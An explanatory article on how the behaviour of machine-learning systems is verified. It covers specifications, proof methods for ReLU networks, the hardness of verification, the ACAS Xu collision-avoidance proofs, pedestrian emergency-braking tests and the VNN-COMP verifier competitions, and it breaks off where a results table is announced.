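# Verifying that machine-learning systems behave predictably: the methods, why they are applied inconsistently, and how much confidence they give

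## What it means to verify the behaviour of a learned system

Verifying a machine-learning system means checking, before people depend on it, that it behaves as its makers intend. The work draws on computer science, statistics and safety engineering, and it has become pressing as companies put learned components into cars, factories and hospitals, where a mistake can injure someone. Engineers gather evidence from mathematical proofs, tests, simulations, records of actual use and expert judgement. The results often seem to conflict. Some of these conflicts are real, but many arise because people use words such as "predictable" and "confidence" to mean different things.

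### Why reading the code is not enough

A neural network is a function that takes in numbers and outputs numbers. In a car's camera system, the input might be the brightness of every pixel in an image, and the output a score for how likely the image is to contain a pedestrian. To compute the output, the network multiplies its inputs by stored numbers called weights, adds up the results, applies a simple rule such as replacing negative sums with zero, and repeats these steps in each layer.

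A programmer chooses how many layers a neural network has, but a training program sets the weights. It starts with arbitrary weights, then repeatedly runs the network on examples that people have labelled with the right answers, measures the error, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce it. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (Cordeiro, Daggitt et al., 2025) describes the common view of neural networks as programs that "emerge from data via training".

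In hand-written braking software, a reader can find the line that compares a distance with a threshold and work out what happens on either side of it. The code of a neural network that detects pedestrians has no such line; it multiplies and adds, and much the same code could be used to read X-rays. Everything specific to detecting pedestrians is in the weights, of which there may be millions, and a reader learns nothing about pedestrians from any one of them. The reader also cannot assume that similar inputs produce similar outputs. According to *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025), small changes to an input may produce "chaotic changes in output", and there is typically no formal theory to rule this out.

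Training examples partly replace the written description used in ordinary engineering. The US National Academies, in *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), treat them as the component's specification and note that it is always incomplete, because nobody can collect every possible input. For inputs that fall between the examples, safety depends on the network interpolating smoothly. The network may also have learned the wrong thing from the examples. One system for telling bears from dogs relied heavily on snow in the background.

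### A network that tells a car when to brake

Automatic emergency braking is a good running example because researchers have published a complete system along with its requirements. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) describe SMIRK, an open-source pedestrian-braking system they built to run in a simulator. Radar finds objects ahead, and a neural network uses camera images to decide whether each object is a pedestrian. The system must brake with full force "if and only if" a collision with a pedestrian is imminent, so a system that always braked or never braked would fail the requirement. Borg and colleagues rated missing a pedestrian as a more severe hazard than braking unnecessarily, although the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but cannot counteract unnecessary braking.

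A specification is a precise statement of which outputs are acceptable for which inputs. It is easy to write for a very simple network, such as one that reads only the distance to an obstacle and the closing speed, and outputs a brake command between 0 and 1. The specification might require a command of at least 0.9 for every distance from 5 to 20 metres and every closing speed from 10 to 20 metres per second. In symbols, for all inputs x, P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)), where f is the network, P is the condition on the input and Q is the condition on the output. A counterexample is an input that meets P but produces an output that violates Q, such as a distance of 12.3 metres and a closing speed of 14.1 metres per second that produce a command of 0.2. One counterexample is enough to show that the network does not meet the specification. Finding none in a million tests does not prove that it does, because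 nearly all the other combinations of distance and speed remain untested.

A verifier is a program that tries to prove or refute such a statement, for instance by tracking whole ranges of values through the layers. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) allows a verifier to answer "true", "false" or "unknown". A verifier is sound if every property it declares true is true, and complete if it declares every true property true (given enough time, in practice). Either is easy to achieve without the other. A verifier that always answers "unknown" is sound. A program that searches for counterexamples and answers "true" when it finds none is complete, as Szász and colleagues observe, but it may miss a counterexample and declare a false property true.

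The camera network is a harder case because P would have to define "this image contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixels. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry (2016) asked in *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* what the specification for such a module could be, and the National Academies still had no general answer in 2025. One of several workarounds engineers use is local robustness, which requires the network's decision on a human-labelled image x* to stay the same for every image x within a small distance ε of it (‖x − x*‖ ≤ ε). This requirement is precise, but it covers only images close to the chosen ones.

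Another approach is to set numerical targets over a collection of labelled images. The SMIRK team allowed the network to miss at most 7% of pedestrians within 50 metres. They also required that, in 99% of five-frame sequences, it miss a pedestrian within 80 metres in no more than one frame, which makes sense because a car's camera captures the same person many times as the car approaches.

Seshia and colleagues preferred to specify the behaviour of the whole car and leave the network's unspecified. US regulators do roughly this in *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*. A car travelling between 10 and 73 km/h must brake automatically for a pedestrian, and on the test track it must not hit a pedestrian mannequin. In a separate test for false activation, automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g to the deceleration that manual braking would produce.

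Verification checks that the system meets a stated requirement. Validation checks that the requirement, and the system built to meet it, serve the real purpose. For example, measuring whether SMIRK misses more than 7% of pedestrians is verification, while asking whether 7% is good enough for people crossing a country road is validation. Machine-learning engineers also use "validation" for the routine checks they run during training to tune the model. *Assuring the Machine Learning Lifecycle* (Ashmore, Calinescu and Paterson, 2019) distinguishes this usage from the engineering one. In ISO 21448, the car-safety standard that Borg and colleagues followed, verification deals with known hazardous scenarios and validation with the search for unknown ones.

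Finally, a system's operating conditions are the range of situations in which it is meant to be used. SMIRK's range is narrow, since its makers designed it for rural roads. They also warn against using it in a real vehicle.

### Four meanings of "predictable"

Practitioners interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) largely agreed that a trustworthy system does its intended job, does it the same way each time, and does nothing else. One, who works on defence surveillance, wanted the outcome of an action to be predictable, which could mean any of the following.

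- **Repeatable:** the same input gives the same output.
- **Bounded:** the outputs stay within stated limits for a whole set of inputs.
- **Known failure rate:** someone has established how often the system fails.
- **Foreseen failures:** someone knows what kinds of failure to expect.

Repeatability is the simplest of these. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) notes that flight software and reactor protection systems must respond deterministically. Many learned systems don't, some because they choose outputs partly at random and some because their hardware doesn't always add numbers in the same order. Repeatability alone is not enough, since a network that ignores every pedestrian is also repeatable.

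A bound, such as the braking specification above, covers inputs that nobody has tried, which repeating a test cannot do. If a verifier proves the specification, the car will command hard braking at 12.3 metres whether or not an engineer ever tested that distance, but the proof does not cover 21 metres.

A failure rate allows for mistakes and measures how often they occur on a particular mix of inputs. Engineers call the mix in actual use the operational profile. If the same car moves from daytime suburbs to unlit roads, its failure rate changes even though the network is the same. The rate also doesn't identify failures in advance. The practitioners called this the "8 out of 10 correct" problem, in which most outputs are right but nobody can tell which ones are wrong.

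Knowing the kinds of failure a system is prone to helps people prepare for them. Rabanser and colleagues even prefer a system that fails in expected ways to one that fails rarely but unpredictably. That preference must depend on how often and how badly each system fails, but the reasoning is easy to follow. If a braking system fails only in fog, the driver can be ready for it.

*PredictaBoard* (2025), a benchmark for language models, defines unpredictability as the lowest expected error that any predictor can reach within a fixed budget of resources. On this definition, predictability depends on who is predicting, so a laboratory with a large budget may foresee failures that a driver cannot.

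### From a checked property to a safe car

*Safe AI* (2022) calls emergency braking safe if it prevents accidents "in prescribed situations", or at least keeps them to a tolerable number. If a verifier returns "true" for some property of the braking network, four conditions must hold before that result is relevant to safety.

1. The specification captures what matters.
2. The model satisfies the specification.
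3. The running software matches the model.
4. The conditions of use match those assumed.

An experiment at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US body that rates cars, shows that a specification can omit conditions that matter. In the institute's standard test the pedestrian dummies wear black shirts and blue trousers, and the Honda CR-V had earned an "advanced" rating at night. Kidd and Spivey (2025), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, drove a CR-V, a Mazda CX-5 and a Subaru Forester at 40 km/h towards an adult dummy dressed in black, in white, in a reflective jacket, or in black with reflective strips on the limbs and joints. The Honda hit the dummy in 84% of its trials, the Mazda in 88% and the Subaru in 2%. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed for the dummy with reflective strips, which help human drivers recognise a moving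 person and resemble those on road workers' clothing.

This study was small, with three cars and at most three trials in each condition, and Kidd and Spivey could not explain the result. It still shows that a good score with one outfit need not carry over to another. They suspect that using standard mannequins may even encourage carmakers to design narrowly for those mannequins.

Most people use "verification" to mean checking whether a model satisfies its specification. Ashmore and colleagues divide this into formal verification, which proves properties of the model, and test-based verification, which measures its performance on data kept out of training. The National Academies judge that formal methods cover only restricted kinds of input change and do not scale to large networks, so engineers must rely on testing.

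Tests sometimes show clearly that a system does not behave as required. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, proposed delaying its automatic emergency braking rule for major carmakers from September 2029 to September 2031. *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years* cites preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble consistently avoiding contact at high speed and in low light.

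A verifier usually analyses an ideal network that computes with exact real numbers, but the car's computer rounds, so the running software can differ from the model. For example, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ comes out as 0 in single precision, a common number format, and as 1 in double precision. The result can also depend on the order of additions, which parallel hardware may change from one run to the next. Szász and colleagues proved that a verifier that is sound for the ideal network can be unsound for the deployed one.

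The car also runs code that resizes the image before it reaches the network and acts on the score afterwards. Cordeiro and colleagues therefore split verification into three proofs: that the network has the required property, that the network together with its input and output code has a corresponding property, and that the whole program is correct as a result.

Seshia and colleagues argue that formal verification needs a model of the environment where the system will be used, as well as a system and a property to check, and that for a self-driving car in rush-hour traffic it may be impossible even to list the variables the model should contain. If engineers make the model very permissive to be safe, the verifier reports many failures that could never happen. Seshia and colleagues suggest identifying the assumptions the proof relies on and having the car monitor them as it drives.

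The US braking rule avoids the difficulty by fixing its test conditions: a dry road, 0 to 40 °C, no rain or fog, and either daylight of at least 2,000 lux or darkness of at most 0.2 lux. Dusk falls between those limits, as does a crosswalk lit to the 20 lux that US highway authorities recommend. Kidd and Spivey's results give little reason to assume that a car that brakes adequately at both limits will also do so between them. With the dummy in white and the headlights on low beam, the Honda did not slow at all on an unlit road, slowed by 95% at 10 lux, and slowed by only 62% at 20 lux.

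A distribution shift is a mismatch between the inputs a system receives in training or testing and those it receives in service. A car can have a component that detects when the car has left its intended conditions. However, the National Academies warn that this detector is often itself a learned component that makes errors, and that its validity depends on assumptions nobody can check before deployment.

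### "Inconsistent" and "confidence"

Two verifiers may return opposite answers for the same network and specification, which is inconsistency in the strict sense. Either at least one answer is wrong or the verifiers model the arithmetic differently, and someone needs to find out which.

A proof and a test can also seem to conflict when both are right. Suppose a verifier proves that the braking network's decision is stable around each of 500 images, and a test campaign then finds that the network misses 7% of pedestrians. The proof shows only that small changes to those images don't change the decision, which can be true even when the decision is wrong. The campaign measures how often the network misses pedestrians across a broad sample.

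Organisations also differ over which methods to use. The safety framework behind SMIRK allows either testing or formal verification, and Borg and colleagues chose testing because it was more mature for networks like theirs. The US rule requires a track test of the whole car but no examination of how the network inside it works. These are differences in practice, and better verifiers alone would not remove them.

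The word "confidence" can also cause confusion because it has two meanings. In statistics, a 95% confidence level describes a procedure. If engineers ran the whole test campaign many times and computed an upper bound on the miss rate each time, the bound would hold in at least 95% of the campaigns. In ordinary speech, confidence is a person's degree of belief, such as an assessor's belief that the car is safe enough to sell. An assessor may accept every step of the calculation and still doubt the car because all the tests took place in dry weather. This belief also draws on other sources, including design reviews and past experience with similar systems.

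In the third sense, confidence is a score that the model itself outputs. SMIRK's detector attaches one to each box it draws around a possible pedestrian. The scores are calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the boxes scored 0.8 do contain pedestrians. A detector that gave every box 0.8 and was right 80% of the time would be perfectly calibrated, but the "8 out of 10" problem would remain because the scores would not help the user tell which boxes were wrong. Rabanser and colleagues therefore also measure discrimination, meaning how well the scores separate successes from failures. Calibration can also fail when conditions change. Scores that were accurate on summer roads may be badly off in snow, so the National Academies advise engineers to calibrate on data as close as possible to what the system will encounter in use.

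## Mathematical proofs about neural networks

To prove something about a neural network for every input in a region, a verifier calculates limits on what the network can output anywhere in that region and compares those limits with the specification. It cannot run the network on each input because there are usually infinitely many.

### A network small enough to check by hand

Take a network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1, and one output:

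y = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₂ − x₁) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)

ReLU, short for "rectified linear unit", is a common function that replaces negative numbers with zero, so ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The specification requires y ≤ 1.5 for every point in the square. This is true because the maximum value of y is 1, which it reaches at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0, among other points. A verifier is not given this maximum and has to prove that y ≤ 1.5 from the weights.

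Interval propagation is the method that needs the least computation. It carries a lower and an upper bound on each value through the network. The smallest value of x₁ − x₂ is −1 and the largest is 1, so the first ReLU outputs a value between 0 and 1. The other two ReLUs have the same output range. Adding the three upper bounds gives y ≤ 3, which is correct but too weak to prove the property, so the verifier has to return "unknown".

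The bound is weak because the method treats the three ReLUs as independent. The first outputs 1 only at the point (1, 0), the second only at (0, 1) and the third only at (1, 1), so no input makes all three output 1. In a deep network, this looseness carries over from each layer to the next and tends to grow. *Formal methods for safety-critical machine learning* (Newcomb and Ochoa, 2026), a review of 46 studies, describes one remedy, which is to run several incomplete verifiers in parallel and, for each neuron, keep only the overlap of their intervals. Each interval provably contains every value the neuron can take, so the overlap does too.

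Linear relaxation does better because it remembers how each quantity depends on the inputs. If a ReLU's input z can run from a negative number l to a positive number u, its graph has a bend at zero. The straight line joining the two ends of the graph never falls below it:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

All three ReLUs in the example have l = −1 and u = 1, which turns the right-hand side into (z + 1)/2. Substituting gives

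y ≤ (x₁ − x₂ + 1)/2 + (x₂ − x₁ + 1)/2 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1 + (x₁ + x₂)/2

The inputs in the first two terms cancel, which does not happen with intervals. The result is largest at (1, 1), where it equals 2. This bound is tighter than 3 but still above the true maximum of 1.5. At that corner the first two ReLUs actually output 0, but the lines bounding them allow ½ each.

A ReLU whose input cannot change sign within the region needs no such line, because it either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero. Kwiatkowska and Zhang (2023), in *When to Trust AI*, call the other ReLUs "unstable", and only these introduce error. Verifiers also need lower bounds, since a later layer may multiply a ReLU's output by a negative weight. Any line αz with α between 0 and 1 is a valid lower bound, so a tool can search for the α that makes the final bound tightest. α,β-CROWN, which won the field's annual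 contest in 2026, takes the α in its name from this search.

### Splitting into cases

When a bound is too weak, a verifier can divide the problem and bound each part separately, a procedure called branch-and-bound. Suppose it splits the example according to whether x₁ exceeds x₂. If x₁ ≥ x₂, the first ReLU equals x₁ − x₂ exactly and the second equals 0. Only the third still needs a line:

y ≤ (x₁ − x₂) + 0 + (x₁ + x₂)/2 = 1.5x₁ − 0.5x₂ ≤ 1.5

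The case x₂ ≥ x₁ gives the same answer with the inputs exchanged. Every point in the square belongs to at least one of the two cases, so the property holds everywhere.

If the specification had required y ≤ 1.2, the verifier could not have proved it in either case and would have split again on the sign of x₁ + x₂ − 1. With x₁ ≥ x₂, the output is then exactly 2x₁ − 1 on one side and x₁ − x₂ on the other, and neither can exceed 1. Branch-and-bound is complete because, in the worst case, it keeps splitting until nothing is left to approximate. If the specification had required y ≤ 0.9, the search would have found a counterexample such as (1, 0). Many tools look for counterexamples before attempting a proof, because a single one shows that the network violates the specification.

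A verifier can also split the input range into smaller boxes. If it divides the square into quarters and applies plain intervals to each, the upper bound is at most 1.5 on three of the quarters and 2 on the one nearest (1, 1). Dividing that quarter into four again brings every bound down to 1.5 or less, so seven boxes prove the property without any lines. This works well with two inputs but is impractical with many, since halving the range of each of 3,072 pixel values would produce 2³⁰⁷² boxes. PyRAT, a French verifier, splits inputs on small problems and ReLUs on large networks (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*).

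The results of SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool entered in that competition, give an idea of how much the splitting contributes. SuperSimple searches for counterexamples, then tries linear bounds, and never splits. On a set of questions about aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that the best tools proved.

### Encodings for general-purpose solvers

Researchers can use a solver built for other purposes instead of writing a dedicated verifier. They translate the question into a search for a counterexample, meaning inputs in the square for which y is greater than 1.5. If the solver shows that there are none, the property holds.

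SMT solvers (the letters stand for "satisfiability modulo theories") decide whether a logical combination of statements, such as linear inequalities, can be true. A ReLU with input b and output f becomes an either-or statement:

(b ≥ 0 and f = b) or (b < 0 and f = 0)

The solver picks one alternative for each ReLU, checks whether the resulting inequalities have a common solution, and backtracks if they do not. A network with n ReLUs has 2ⁿ combinations of alternatives, so the example, which has three ReLUs, has eight.

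*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) introduced a solver that avoids most of these combinations. It extends the simplex method, a standard procedure for systems of linear inequalities. The solver assigns tentative values to all the variables, lets a ReLU's output be temporarily inconsistent with its input, and then repairs the inconsistencies one by one. In their experiments, it split on a ReLU only after repairing it five times. It also kept narrowing the possible range of each variable, and the narrowed ranges often settled all the remaining ReLUs after it had split on about 10% of them.

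Mixed-integer solvers optimise a linear expression under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, give an encoding that uses a switch d for each ReLU. If the input z lies between −M and M, it reads:

z = f − s, f ≥ 0, s ≥ 0, f ≤ M(1 − d), s ≤ Md, d ∈ {0, 1}

When d is 0, s must be 0 and the output f equals z. When d is 1, f must be 0. With M = 1, a solver that maximises y in the example will eventually return 1, the true maximum.

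Such a solver usually begins by letting d take any value between 0 and 1. The largest output this allows is (z + 1)/2, the same line as before, so its first bound on the example is again 2. It then branches on the switches, so overall it does much the same work as a dedicated verifier. It also depends on a good M for every ReLU, because a needlessly large one loosens the first bound. For small networks, α,β-CROWN combines the two approaches by computing tight ranges itself and passing them to a mixed-integer solver.

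### Why some cases must be hard

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample to a specification made of linear inequalities is an NP-complete problem. A yes-or-no problem is NP-complete if a "yes" is quick to check given suitable evidence, and if every other problem with that feature can be translated into it. No known method solves any NP-complete problem quickly in all cases.

The proof starts from a logic puzzle called 3-SAT, which asks for true-or-false values that satisfy a list of clauses such as "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a network can compute that clause as

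1 − ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c))

which equals 1 if at least one part of the clause is true and 0 if none is. Adding up the outputs for n clauses gives n exactly when all of them are satisfied. A verifier that could always decide quickly whether the network can output n would therefore solve every such puzzle quickly.

Katz and colleagues published this argument in 2017, and Sälzer and Lange later found gaps in it. In one step, Katz and colleagues tried to exclude inputs other than 0 and 1 by computing ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) for a small ε and requiring the result to lie between 0 and ε. But x = ½ gives 0, which meets that requirement. Requiring the result to equal ε would leave only 0 and 1. Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof and strengthened it, showing that the problem stays NP-complete even for networks with a single hidden layer and one output, and even when the weights take only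 one negative value, zero and one positive value.

They also traced the difficulty to choosing among the possible combinations of active ReLUs, meaning those that pass their input on. Once the combination is fixed, a computer can solve the remaining linear inequalities in polynomial time. If the number of ReLUs stays below some fixed limit, the whole problem can be solved in polynomial time.

This theorem means that, unless many famously hard problems turn out to be easy, every complete verifier will be extremely slow on some networks, though the network in a particular car may not be one of them. The theorem does not restrict incomplete methods such as interval propagation, which always finishes quickly because it can return "unknown".

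In practice, the difficulty of verification depends on how many ReLUs are unstable over the region in question. Ladner and colleagues describe Relusplitter, a program that makes a property harder to verify by rewriting the network to compute the same function with more unstable ReLUs. Their competition also included 100 random 3-SAT problems with up to 100 variables, encoded as networks much as in the hardness proof, and four tools solved all of them. Still, each additional unstable ReLU can double the number of cases, so faster computers alone will not make it feasible to verify large networks.

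### The aircraft collision-avoidance networks

The best-known proofs concern ACAS Xu, a system being developed to keep unmanned aircraft from colliding with other aircraft. Its designers had computed the right advice for each situation in advance and stored it in a table of more than 2 gigabytes, which raised concerns about memory on certified aircraft hardware. They explored replacing the table with 45 small neural networks that together use less than 3 megabytes.

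Each network has 300 ReLU neurons in six hidden layers. It takes five inputs: the distance to the intruding aircraft, the angle to it, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. It outputs a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. Which of the 45 networks is used depends on the previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

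Earlier certification work on the system had included 1.5 million simulated encounters, but Katz and colleagues argued that no number of simulations could rule out a fault between the tested points. General-purpose solvers failed on most of eight simple problems about two of the networks, with four hours allowed for each problem. Two well-known SMT solvers solved none, two others solved two each, and the mixed-integer solver Gurobi solved three. Reluplex solved all eight, each in 93 seconds or less.

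The team then checked ten properties. Two of them state that a network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead in certain situations. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks it tried, and the quicker of the two took about five minutes per network on average. Another property requires a strong right turn whenever an intruder is close by and coming from the left. That proof took more than five hours, and the slowest single proof took just over two days. Reluplex timed out on one property. On another, it timed out for four of the 45 networks and proved the property for the other 41, using about 1.5 million splits in total. That is a tiny fraction of the possible combinations, since the 300 ReLUs in each network allow 2³⁰⁰, or about 10⁹⁰.

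Two of the properties turned out to be false. One required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-scoring advice when the intruder is distant and much slower. Reluplex found counterexamples in 35 networks, but the team later judged the behaviour acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice. The fault was therefore in the specification, which is a matter of validation. For the other property, Reluplex found a real defect after 11 hours, a situation in which a network disagreed with the original table. Simulations had already shown the same discrepancy, and the team planned to remove it by retraining.

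In 2026 three tools settled all 186 combinations of property and network in the standard version of this benchmark, with a limit of 116 seconds for each. They proved 139 and found counterexamples to 47. Some of the gain came from graphics processors, which most of the computers had, but much of it came from better bounds and splitting. The original problem is essentially solved for networks of this size and kind.

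The proofs cover only the advice itself. Whether following it prevents collisions also depends on how both aircraft move, and Katz and colleagues left that question for later work.

### What verifiers can handle in 2026

Verifiers now work on far larger networks. The table shows what α,β-CROWN settled in some of the benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues report. All of them except ACAS Xu involve images, and all the image benchmarks except those for image generators test local robustness.

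| Networks | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Counterexample | Unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| CIFAR-100 image classifiers | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet image classifier | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | about 150,000 | 18 | 0 | 0 |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
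| Image generators joined to distance estimators | 0.5–68 million | 5 | 8 | 12 | 1 |

The number of parameters is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is the largest network in the table, and α,β-CROWN proved every specification for it, though some of those specifications let only a single pixel change. The tool had much more difficulty with the transformers, which are about two thousand times smaller. The proportions also depend on how people chose the specifications. For the CIFAR-100, TinyImageNet and transformer benchmarks, the proposers left out images that a simple method could verify, so the tool would do better on ordinary test images.

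The benchmark for object detection, the task closest to finding pedestrians, uses a much reduced version of the detector YOLOv2 on images of 52 by 52 pixels. It requires that at least one box still identify the same object with sufficient confidence under any small change to the image. The best tool proved this for 66 of 72 images. The detector in a car uses a far larger network and larger images.

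Engineers can make a network easier to verify by changing how they train it, for example by penalising loose interval bounds, but the proofs still take a lot of computation and the network loses accuracy. Ladner and colleagues report results for six such networks, which Konstantin Kaulen, one of the competition's organisers, trained on small photographs. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN ran out of time on 2,994 of 60,000 images. One network classified 84% of its test images correctly, and the tool proved that 66% were both correct and robust when each colour value could shift by up to 2 steps out of 255. For a network of the same design trained to withstand shifts of up to 8 steps, the figures were 57% and 35%.

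Transformers, the architecture behind today's language models, are harder to verify because they multiply computed values together and use smoothly curved functions, which need different bounds from the ReLU line. The two transformers in the table have two and three layers, and their designers replaced one standard component with a simpler one. They classify only about 60% of their test images correctly. Another tool, ACT, reported proofs for all 200 images, but it gave wrong answers elsewhere in the competition, and this benchmark contains few counterexamples that could expose an error.

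Work on actual language models has so far relaxed the standard of proof. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) examines whether GPT-2's choice of next token (a word or part of a word) survives small changes to the numbers that represent the text. GPT-2 is a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, far smaller than the language models people use in 2026. The method derives bounds from the network's derivatives and widens them by a safety multiplier. With a multiplier of 2.0, no bounds were wrong in 450 checks on GPT-2 and a smaller model. Raising the multiplier from 1.5 to 2.0 also cut the share of cases certified at one size of change from 54% to 40%. Because experiments determined the multiplier, the result is a carefully tested estimate, not a sound proof.

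### Why most image proofs concern local robustness

Even with a faster verifier, engineers would still need to state precisely what to verify. The ACAS Xu engineers could write "the intruder is directly ahead" as a range of angles because the network takes an angle as input. A camera network takes brightness values as input, and no one can write down which combinations of them show a pedestrian. A formula that did so could replace the network.

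Cordeiro and colleagues describe the problem in terms of the data manifold, the set of inputs a network will meet in operation. Requirements should apply to that set, but it usually has no precise mathematical definition. The usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known examples. This leads to local robustness, which applies to any classifier and needs only a labelled image and a distance ε.

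There is no natural choice of ε. Kwiatkowska and Zhang define the maximal safe radius of an input as the largest ε for which the decision cannot change. A proof at one radius shows that the maximal safe radius is at least that large, a counterexample shows that it is smaller, and repeated trials narrow the range. Katz and colleagues tested several radii at five arbitrary points on one ACAS Xu network. At one point, the network was robust at 0.025 but not at 0.05. At another, it was robust at every radius tested, but the proof took 6 seconds at 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1, since a larger region generally makes more ReLUs unstable.

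Local robustness covers an enormous number of images but very few of the changes a driver would care about. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels contains 3,072 values. If each value can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷², or about 10¹⁴⁶⁵, variants. Nearly all of them are the original with faint noise. If the pedestrian takes half a step to the left, the pixels along the edge of the body change by far more than one step, and the new image falls outside the region. Increasing ε enough to include it would also include images in which the pedestrian has disappeared into the background, where the decision should change.

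Local robustness is still worth checking, because accurate networks often lack it. One benchmark in the 2026 competition uses three traffic-sign classifiers, two of which identify more than 95% of German signs correctly. It tests whether their classifications stay the same when each pixel value changes by up to 1, 3, 5, 10 or 15. The best tool found counterexamples in 36 of 45 cases, and no tool proved robustness in any. A counterexample reveals a real weakness, but a proof of robustness would rule out only one kind of error near the chosen images.

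Global robustness is a stronger requirement that covers every pair of nearby inputs and needs no labelled examples. To check it, Katz and colleagues placed two copies of the network side by side, which doubled the number of ReLUs and meant searching the whole input space. They managed this only for small networks. VNN-LIB, the standard language for specifications, could not express a comparison between two copies until a version released in 2026.

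### Verifying realistic changes

One way to address the specification problem is to use a second neural network to model what realistic images look like. This generative model turns a few numbers into an image, and engineers can verify it together with the network under test. The region then consists of generator settings, such as distance or lighting, and the verifier covers every image those settings produce.

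The image generators in the table work this way, and their task is related to automatic braking. Each one draws the view from a car with another vehicle ahead, given the intended distance and four numbers that control the surroundings. A second network then estimates the distance from the image, and the specification requires this estimate to stay close to the intended distance. With only five inputs to consider, α,β-CROWN settled 20 of the 21 questions, including some about the larger networks, and 12 of the answers were counterexamples. A counterexample could mean either that the second network misjudged a good image or that the generator drew the vehicle at the wrong distance.

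The same idea has worked for a simulated aircraft that steers along a taxiway by camera and for handwritten digits slanted by a generator. Six tools settled all 72 questions about the digits. These proofs cover only the images the generator can produce, and a camera may see others. The Honda and Mazda that failed to slow for a pedestrian dummy with reflective strips show the danger. If the generator's training images contained no such clothing, a proof about its output would probably not cover that case. Using a generator spares engineers from having to define a pedestrian, but they then have to show by testing that the generator is realistic enough.

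Geometry can replace the generator when the change is simple. The MetaRoom benchmark uses detailed three-dimensional scans of rooms to calculate how each pixel varies as a camera moves or turns, and tests whether a classifier still recognises the object. Four tools proved 93 of 100 cases. The camera movements are real physical changes that don't have to be learned from data, but they are on the order of a hundredth of a millimetre.

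For text, the difficulty is deciding which sentences mean the same thing. The safeNLP benchmark starts from questions such as whether the user is talking to a robot, generates paraphrases, and converts each one into 30 numbers. The specification covers every point in the smallest box that contains all the paraphrases. The best tools settled all 1,080 verification problems and found counterexamples in 662. Some of these counterexamples may not correspond to any possible sentence, because the box also includes the points between the paraphrases. Paraphrases that the generator did not produce may also lie outside the box.

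### Proofs over every state of a controller

The other approach is to verify the parts of a system whose inputs have a physical meaning. A controller that reads position and speed has a state space made up of all combinations of those values. Engineers can set limits on this space without collecting examples, then specify a property that must hold in every state within those limits.

A benchmark called cersyve does this for common control tasks with two to six state variables. Each controller comes with a second network trained to mark some states as safe. The verifier must show that every marked state obeys the safety rule and that the controller never moves the system from a marked state to an unmarked one. If both hold, a system that starts in a marked state stays safe indefinitely. The best tools proved six of the twelve networks correct and found counterexamples for the other six.

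These guarantees are much broader than local robustness because they leave no gaps between examples. But they are limited to small systems, such as the cersyve networks, which have between 1,000 and 4,000 parameters. They also depend on a model of how the system moves. In a related benchmark on keeping a small drone stable, that model is a neural network trained to approximate the drone's physics, so the 68 proofs that α,β-CROWN found there apply to the approximation.

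For automatic braking, a verifier could cover every combination of distance and closing speed that a small controller might receive. The proof would not cover the sensors that measure the distance or the camera network that decides whether the object is a pedestrian. If that network mistakes a pedestrian for a shadow, the controller may never receive the input for which it was proven to brake.

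## Testing the verifiers themselves

A bug in a verifier can produce a "proof" of a false property, and the user is unlikely to notice. An engineer can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a result of "true" covers infinitely many inputs and rests on calculations that nobody reads. Researchers therefore test verifiers much as they test other software, by comparing them with one another and by giving them problems with known answers.

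### How the annual competition scores an answer

The largest comparison is VNN-COMP, the field's yearly competition. The 2025 edition had seven ranked tools and 16 regular benchmarks, which the participants selected by vote (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The organisers ran every tool themselves on rented machines of equal cost, with at most six hours for each benchmark.

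A correct answer scored 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and a timeout or "unknown" scored zero, so guessing raises the expected score only if the guess is right more than 15 times in 16.

For most of the questions, however, nobody knows the right answer. When two tools disagree, the organisers require a counterexample from the one that reports a violation. They run the network on it, and if the output violates the specification, every tool that reported a proof is wrong. If no tool supplies a valid counterexample, all the reported proofs count as correct. A tool therefore loses points for a false proof only when a competitor finds a counterexample, so the competition can undercount false proofs, and the organisers can't tell by how much.

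### Results in 2025 and 2026

All seven tools entered again in 2026, when the regular track had grown to 24 benchmarks with 3,373 questions. In the table, "wrong" includes cases where a tool reported a violation but its counterexample was missing or invalid. The organisers scored the 2025 results twice, once exactly and once with a small numerical tolerance.

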